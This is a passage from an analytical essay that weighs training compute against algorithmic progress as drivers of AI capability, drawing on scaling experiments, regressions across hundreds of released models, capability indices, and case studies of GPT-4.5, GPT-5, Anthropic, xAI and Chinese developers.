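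transformer's advantage ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each time the LSTM's compute, C, rises tenfold, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the improvements made since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Moving from the 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule gives another 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The gains from both grew with compute.

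Some algorithmic progress therefore helps only if compute grows too. By this reconstruction, a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from the same ideas. The rest of the gain required larger training runs as well as better methods. Limits on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, because a design that works well at scale may look ordinary in a small test.

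The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction changes the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even if the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay the same. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap, just as better settings changed the slope of the 2020 law.

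The 3.7-fold gain comes from a calculation that assumes developers followed the 2020 advice and then switched to the Chinchilla rule. The calculation also uses the faulty Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants, the gain is about 2.3-fold.

Evidence from more recent years points to larger gains at a fixed scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer and its loss is a fixed target, so this gain cannot be due to the switch from LSTMs or to larger budgets. Much of the difference from Gundlach and colleagues' results may be because they stopped at 2023 and did not test improvements in data.

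### From lower loss to useful abilities

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in performance. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with common misconceptions, Chinchilla's accuracy without worked examples was 43.6 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent for Gopher.

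Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. A lower loss is therefore good evidence that a model will do better on average across many tasks, but not of which abilities will improve or whether the model will behave better.

Loss figures are also hard to compare between studies, because they depend on the test text and on how software splits it into tokens. They can mislead even within a study. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to benchmarks such as MMLU, where they thought this problem was smaller.

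### Adding compute to reinforcement learning

Experiments on reinforcement learning avoid part of this problem because they measure how often a model solves a task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how success on mathematics problems grows with training. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 problems, of which the researchers kept 1,000 out of training for testing. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, to an S-shaped curve:

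R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 50 per cent of the gain at C_mid, 80 per cent at twice that compute and 94 per cent at four times, after which further compute adds very little.

In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted results for the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the final method differed by only about 0.02. If the fitted curves are right, the older method could not have achieved that gain with any amount of extra compute. The same change mattered much less after the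 team made its other improvements.

The starting model also mattered. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so compute used in the original training can make later training more productive. In runs with small batches, however, scores on the held-out problems kept rising after results on separate benchmarks had stalled.

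Predictable curves also depend on choosing the right measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents in two simulated environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well. The team then compared the agents' scores on the same set of game levels to give each agent an Elo rating, as in chess. The ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would win about four in five comparisons between them.

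The trend predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. But the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily at every stage, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

A higher success rate need not mean that a model can solve new kinds of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open-weight models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They compared success on a single attempt with the share of problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is:

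1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Success over many attempts therefore shows whether the model can solve it at all, even if it rarely does.

Reinforcement learning usually raised the single-attempt score in mathematics, but it often reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, Qwen's single-attempt score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and its score over 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

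The training made both models better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they are weak evidence of what much longer training would do.

### Adding compute at inference

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which draws on 1.4 million sampled attempts, distinguishes three ways to do this. A model can reason for longer before answering. It can produce several complete answers, from which software picks one by a vote or a check. Software can also search through partial answers and develop the most promising ones. The methods differ in cost and in how they fail, so a claim that ten times more inference compute improves results means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

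Repeated attempts are most useful when there is a way to check whether an answer is correct, such as a program that tests computer code. Otherwise the right answer may be among a thousand attempts with no reliable way to find it.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared test-time scaling methods on eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No method was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the performance of the best available method always rose with the compute budget.

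Adding compute by lengthening a model's reasoning can eventually lower its accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers limited the models' reasoning to between 500 and 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2 and 24.8 per cent of the problems. Accuracy rose with diminishing returns until about 12,000 tokens and then fell. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because, with 60 problems, a single answer changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

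## Statistical comparisons of released models

To study full-sized models, researchers have to compare the ones developers have already released, which differ in compute, data and method all at once.

### Why compute and method are hard to separate

Suppose a model's capability depends on its training compute, C, and on methods that improve steadily with time, t:

capability = k × log₁₀(C) + m × t

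Here k is the capability gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and m is the yearly gain from better methods. If every developer multiplies its compute C by five each year, log₁₀(C) rises by 0.7 a year and capability rises by 0.7k + m. The data can then be used to estimate only this sum. A rise of 10 points a year fits k = 10 and m = 3, where compute accounts for 70 per cent of progress, just as well as k = 2 and m = 8.6, where it accounts for 14 per cent.

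To separate the effect of compute from that of newer methods, researchers need models for which the two did not increase together. A small model released late combines new methods with little compute. When one developer trains a family of models at several sizes with the same data and methods, the differences in their performance mostly reflect compute.

### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a public leaderboard for open-weight models. It calculates each model's compute from its parameters and training tokens. It measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, and adjusts the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

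A score y cannot go above 100 per cent, so the researchers converted it to log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which have no upper limit. A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 90 per cent becomes about 2.2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage at any given amount of compute, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder captures what is specific to an individual model.

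A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, which raises a score of 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.79)), or about 69 per cent. The same increase raises 10 per cent to 20, and 90 per cent to only 95. The coefficient is fairly uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 1.2, so the model that started at 50 per cent could score anywhere from 60 to 76.

Dividing another effect by the coefficient converts it into compute. The period effect was 0.692 higher in the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, than in the first, which ended in September 2023:

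10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain from shared methods is roughly 3.4-fold a year.

Developers also differed in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed to reach the same score, and DeepSeek needed a little under half. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether they were more efficient than small developers. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

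### All models and the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Developer and period together explain 21 per cent, and 47 per cent is unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation comes from the make-up of the sample. About 770 of the models derive from 211 base models, which other people then adapted. When Mertens and colleagues had no separate token count for an adapted model, they used its base model's count, so compute explains little of the difference between models with the same base.

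The researchers attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, and 88 per cent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

These figures are consistent with the 32 per cent, which concerns why scores differ across the 809 models. Many of those models used similar amounts of compute, so other differences mattered more. The 88 per cent concerns what contributed to the score of a single model, GPT-4.5, which the researchers estimate used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is small by comparison.

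The 88 per cent figure also depends on the baseline chosen for compute, because a model with no compute has no score to compare. The published shares are consistent with the coefficients if the baseline is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Changes between two models do not require a baseline and are easier to interpret. The table gives these changes in log-odds for frontier and small models.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
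|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

By this estimate, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score from 30 to about 89 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored lower than that because it used its compute less efficiently than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model.

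### Old scores from smaller models

The last column of the table shows how the same methods affect the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Google's Flan-UL2 passed 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro in January 2023 with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4, a fiftieth of the compute. Shared methods and company know-how had added 1.5 to the log-odds. A developer can use such a gain either to raise the score or to save compute, and Nvidia used it to save compute. With smaller developers included, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for that score fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

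Some of this saving is compute that the figures leave out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what remained, which took about 10^21.4 FLOP. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written. Both depended on larger models whose training compute isn't counted, which partly explains why the compute needed to match old frontier scores falls quite quickly.

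### How much the frontier result can bear

The 5,000-fold increase is the least reliable number in the study. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, the increase was about 630-fold, and compute contributed 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds.

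Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that rely on this website. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2 per cent and an 80-fold increase in compute. The entries in their table for this comparison add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5. The scores imply a rise of 1.8, and compute accounts for 1.5 of that, or about 80 per cent.

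That check is also flawed, because the researchers' compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 matches the model's full 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, and only 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token. Based on the active parameters, it used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would explain roughly a quarter of the rise at the same coefficient. That estimate is rough, because correcting every mixture of experts in the data would also change the coefficient.

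The starting point is also a problem, because Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data but not the frontier model of 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and it scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 114 for Llama 2 70B. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, or roughly 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that growth adds about 0.9, not far above the 0.7 from shared methods.

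Larger models may also gain less from compute than the average model. In a separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficient was 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that coefficient, the same conversion makes shared methods equivalent to about 51 times more compute over the period, instead of 7.5 times. The figure is very rough because the sample is small, but it lowers compute's share further.

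Even allowing for these problems, compute is a major cause of frontier progress, but there is little support for putting its share as high as 80 to 90 per cent.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

MMLU-Pro is a single test, and a single test covers only a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so the researchers estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the overlaps:

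score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions.

The method uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any link between ability and compute comes from the data. On this scale, frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

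To separate compute from method, Ho and colleagues turned to three families of Meta's models: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Within each family, Meta used much the same data and methods at every size. The researchers fitted this line, using natural logarithms:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope, k, averaged 0.168. The researchers then held k fixed and calculated b, the quality of the method, for every frontier model whose compute they could estimate. Because b rose by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

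Given this slope, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units a year, and better methods add about 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 that the researchers measured directly, so compute and better methods each supplied about half of the progress.

The even split between compute and better methods depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate the slope. With Llama 2, compute's share is about 55 per cent, and better methods reduce the compute needed fourfold each year. With Llama 3.1, compute's share is about a third, and the yearly reduction is 20-fold. Across the three families, the yearly reduction could be anywhere from none to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 estimate least, but found no good reason to exclude it. They also assume that a better method reduces compute by the same proportion at every scale, which the experiments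 with older network designs contradict.

### The change in pace after September 2024

Epoch AI's ECI applies the Rosetta Stone method to newer data, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The record begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 at 126, and GPT-4.5 reached 138 almost two years later. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, while the frontier of other models had risen by 6 points a year. There was also a one-off jump, and by the time GPT-4.5 appeared, the trend line for reasoning models was about 8 points above the line for other models.

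Several analyses found that progress sped up, though they do not all agree on when. Two of them date the change to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The earlier one, by Epoch AI, found that growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled. However, Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time in simulated data that had none.

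Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a tougher test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of three records and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The records were the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. In all three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the later part best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also predicted it well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

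A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code without any tools, a setting that developers have not emphasized in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to check.

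Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026, when the trend pointed to about 168 with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. One score at the edge of the range is weak evidence of a second acceleration. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

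### Whether training compute sped up to match

The records show no matching change in training compute, and Epoch AI still describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate. The recent records are too sparse to rule out some acceleration, but the Rosetta Stone results can be used to estimate how large it would have had to be.

One unit on the Rosetta Stone scale equals about 24 ECI points, so ten times more compute adds roughly 9.2 points. If compute alone had raised the pace from 6 to 14 points a year, the extra 8 points would have required another factor of 10^(8 ÷ 9.2), or about 7.4, every year. Training compute would have had to grow 37-fold a year instead of fivefold.

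The idea fails even under a more generous assumption. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, and Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about ten times as much training compute. It scores 15 ECI points higher. At that rate, training compute would still have had to grow 17-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute supply grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so the company could have kept up that pace only briefly, by taking chips away from experiments and users.

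New training methods and heavier use of inference are the more likely causes. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, but R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3, about as much as the frontier had previously gained in a year. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, and the one that reasons at length scores 5.7 points higher.

Reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and larger inference budgets all arrived within a few months of each other, so statistics on release dates cannot show how much each contributed. All three also need compute that the estimates for each model mostly leave out, so the regressions count some uses of compute as improvements in method. The acceleration weakens the case that larger training runs on general text drove recent progress. AI compute as a whole may still have played a large role, since reasoning models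 gave developers new ways to raise scores by using more compute.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. When they added those models back, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. Ho and colleagues included reasoning models, which helps explain why they attribute more to method than Mertens and colleagues do.

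### Tests that run out, and causes that move together

Benchmarks become less informative as scores approach the maximum. GPT-4.5 had reached 84.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro by early 2025. Near the maximum, a few questions with wrong official answers can hide a real difference between models, and the log-odds formula magnifies small errors. Combining benchmarks helps only while some of them remain hard. Few models have done well on the newest tests, so the estimated difficulties of those tests are unreliable and probably too high.

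Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A combined score can also hide what a model is good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took the overall record with 166, it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A developer that concentrates on what the benchmarks test will appear to have made broader progress than it has. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found larger gains from shared methods (11-fold instead of 7.5-fold) and much wider differences between models from the same company. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

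Even with better measurement, the effect of compute would be hard to isolate because developers do not assign it at random. They usually reserve their largest runs for designs that did well in smaller tests, and the companies that can pay for those runs can also pay for better data and more researchers. A regression may therefore attribute to compute some of the gains from data and staff. Developer effects correct for this only if a company's advantages stay the same from year to year.

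A regression on released models can also understate the role of compute. It counts only the estimated compute used to train each model and omits the compute used for the experiments that led to it. It therefore attributes the resulting improvements to better methods, even where the laboratory needed the chips to find them.

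## Cases in which compute and capability did not move together

More compute has not always produced a better model. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, did not outperform GPT-5, a smaller model released six months later. The developers with the most chips have not always had the best models, and US limits on chip exports have not left Chinese developers far behind. In each case, compute was not the only difference.

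### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet but did not publish its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used LifeArchitect.ai's figure of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about seven times the top of this range.

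Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 A100s and 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. That is roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation, so GPT-4.5 used between 5 and 22 times as much. OpenAI was aiming for a tenfold jump. GPT-4.5's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train the model across several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*).

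The scores below, in per cent, come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). GPT-4o was the company's main model at the time, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
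| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, so the larger run produced a better model. It disappointed people because o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics and had probably needed much less compute. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with at most 30 per cent more compute. Even on the highest of those estimates, o3-mini used about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the low estimate for GPT-4.5.

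OpenAI also charged more for GPT-4.5, at $150 per million output tokens compared with $10 for the late-2024 version of GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, while multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 gives about $130 million. Amodei also denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would rule out distillation from a bigger model.

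OpenAI seemed unsure how to describe the release. A leaked version of the model's safety documentation called it "not a frontier model". OpenAI removed the line and told reporters it was inaccurate, according to VentureBeat. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Big Technology that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

The ECI partly supports Chen. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4 after two years, or 6 points a year, which was the usual pace for models without reasoning. But the Rosetta Stone estimates imply that ten times more compute adds about 9 points, so better methods over those two years would account for only about 3. GPT-4.5 therefore probably used its compute less efficiently than most models of its time, as Mertens and colleagues also found in their regression.

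### GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the ECI, 12 points above GPT-4.5. It very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns from general text, as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive.

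Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million respectively, cutting the total cost by a factor of about nine. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but running a model that large through practice problems is slow and expensive, and the company would have needed to run more experiments and collect more training problems. It was also falling behind Anthropic in coding and wanted a new model quickly.

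A shortage of chips is another possible explanation. You estimates that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size earlier GPT generations had led people to expect, would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. On the assumptions used above, it would have needed about 325,000 H100s for 90 days, or 64 to 85 per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024. This explains why OpenAI did not train a much larger model than GPT-4.5, but not why GPT-5 took less compute than a run the company had already completed. The change in post-training is a better explanation for GPT-5's lower compute.

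GPT-5's smaller final training run also did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and part of that paid for the experiments behind the new methods. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the claim that a larger final run gives a better model, but not to the claim that developers with more compute make better models.

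OpenAI would have had little reason to return to larger runs if additional pretraining had stopped improving its models. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that it would return to them, because post-training could not keep producing gains with so little compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and each further increase after that requires a large amount of compute.

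The prediction seems to have been right. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from OpenAI's largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips were Nvidia Grace Blackwells. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them could match even the high estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about 65 days.

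Such clusters had become much easier to find. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about two runs at ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had needed several clusters for a run of that larger size in 2024.

Astra scored 166 on the ECI at its release. OpenAI's best model in June, GPT-5.5 Pro, had scored 160, according to ProPakistani. The improvement varied by test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 64.6 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, compared with 22.4 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment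 research together, so the release does not establish how much of the gain came from the larger run. OpenAI still considered a larger run worth paying for, which counts against the view that scaling had ended. GPT-4.5 discredited only the narrower strategy of putting nearly all new training compute into pretraining.

### Developers with more compute and weaker models

Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimates. OpenAI had already promoted its compute advantage to investors. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating the growth in demand. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI in June 2026 with a score of 161, and the company led or tied for the lead in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

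This looks like strong evidence against compute until one works out how large a lead OpenAI's extra chips should have bought. If ten times more compute is worth about 9 ECI points, then:

expected difference = 9.2 × log₁₀(1.74 ÷ 1.19) ≈ 1.5 points

Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Even if it also had only 42 per cent as much compute, the expected difference in capability would be 3.5 points. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so OpenAI's advantage was equivalent to between one and three months of progress. A slightly better method, or a release a few weeks later, could offset it.

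The dates of the compute figures also matter, because chips bought today affect models released months later. If Epoch AI's dates are right, GPT-4.5 was released about five months after its main training run ended. The end-2025 figures therefore suit Claude Fable 5 better than Claude Fable 5.2, and Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. By the autumn, Anthropic had much more compute. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's quarterly compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Anthropic had also rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Some of this compute was for serving customers, whose demand was growing quickly, so the spending alone does not show that Anthropic was short of compute for training.

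The top-ranked model also changes often, so a comparison on any one date depends heavily on which developer released a model most recently. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

SpaceXAI is a less clear exception than it seems. In November 2026 its Colossus 2 was the largest known AI site. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk said that month that the company's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. But SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026. Colossus 2 also reached its current size too late to have helped Grok 4.8 much.

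Grok 4.8 was also smaller than the older Grok 4, by Musk's figures. He put it at 2.5 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report, and had put Grok 4 at 3 trillion. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the model was still undergoing reinforcement learning and its scores were still rising. Musk blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of the company's software for reinforcement learning and inference. The team had also made extensive changes to its fine-tuning data. More chips would not have solved these engineering and data problems.

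Grok 4 is the better counterexample. Its training run is the largest Epoch AI knows of, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which had smaller training runs. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Some observers suspect that xAI lacked better methods that its rivals had found through experiments. That explanation fits the statistical studies, in which models with similar compute differ widely in performance.

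Meta is also hard to fit to the claim that more compute brings more capability. Its AI laboratory had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described the company as spending heavily to catch up. Meta did not focus decisively on frontier models until late 2025, so part of the gap may be a lag. Across all five developers, the largest compute estimate is less than three times the smallest, which corresponds to a difference of about 4 ECI points. That difference is too small to predict which developer will have the best model.

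### Chinese developers under chip limits

The compute gap between American and Chinese developers is much larger. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of roughly one million H100 chips, less than OpenAI alone was using.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B earlier that year. DeepSeek nevertheless reported better results than Llama's on most of the tests it ran. It said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips, while Meta had used 16,384 H100s. Much of the saving in compute came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. American developers could use the same design, so it narrowed the gap between them and DeepSeek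 only until they adopted it.

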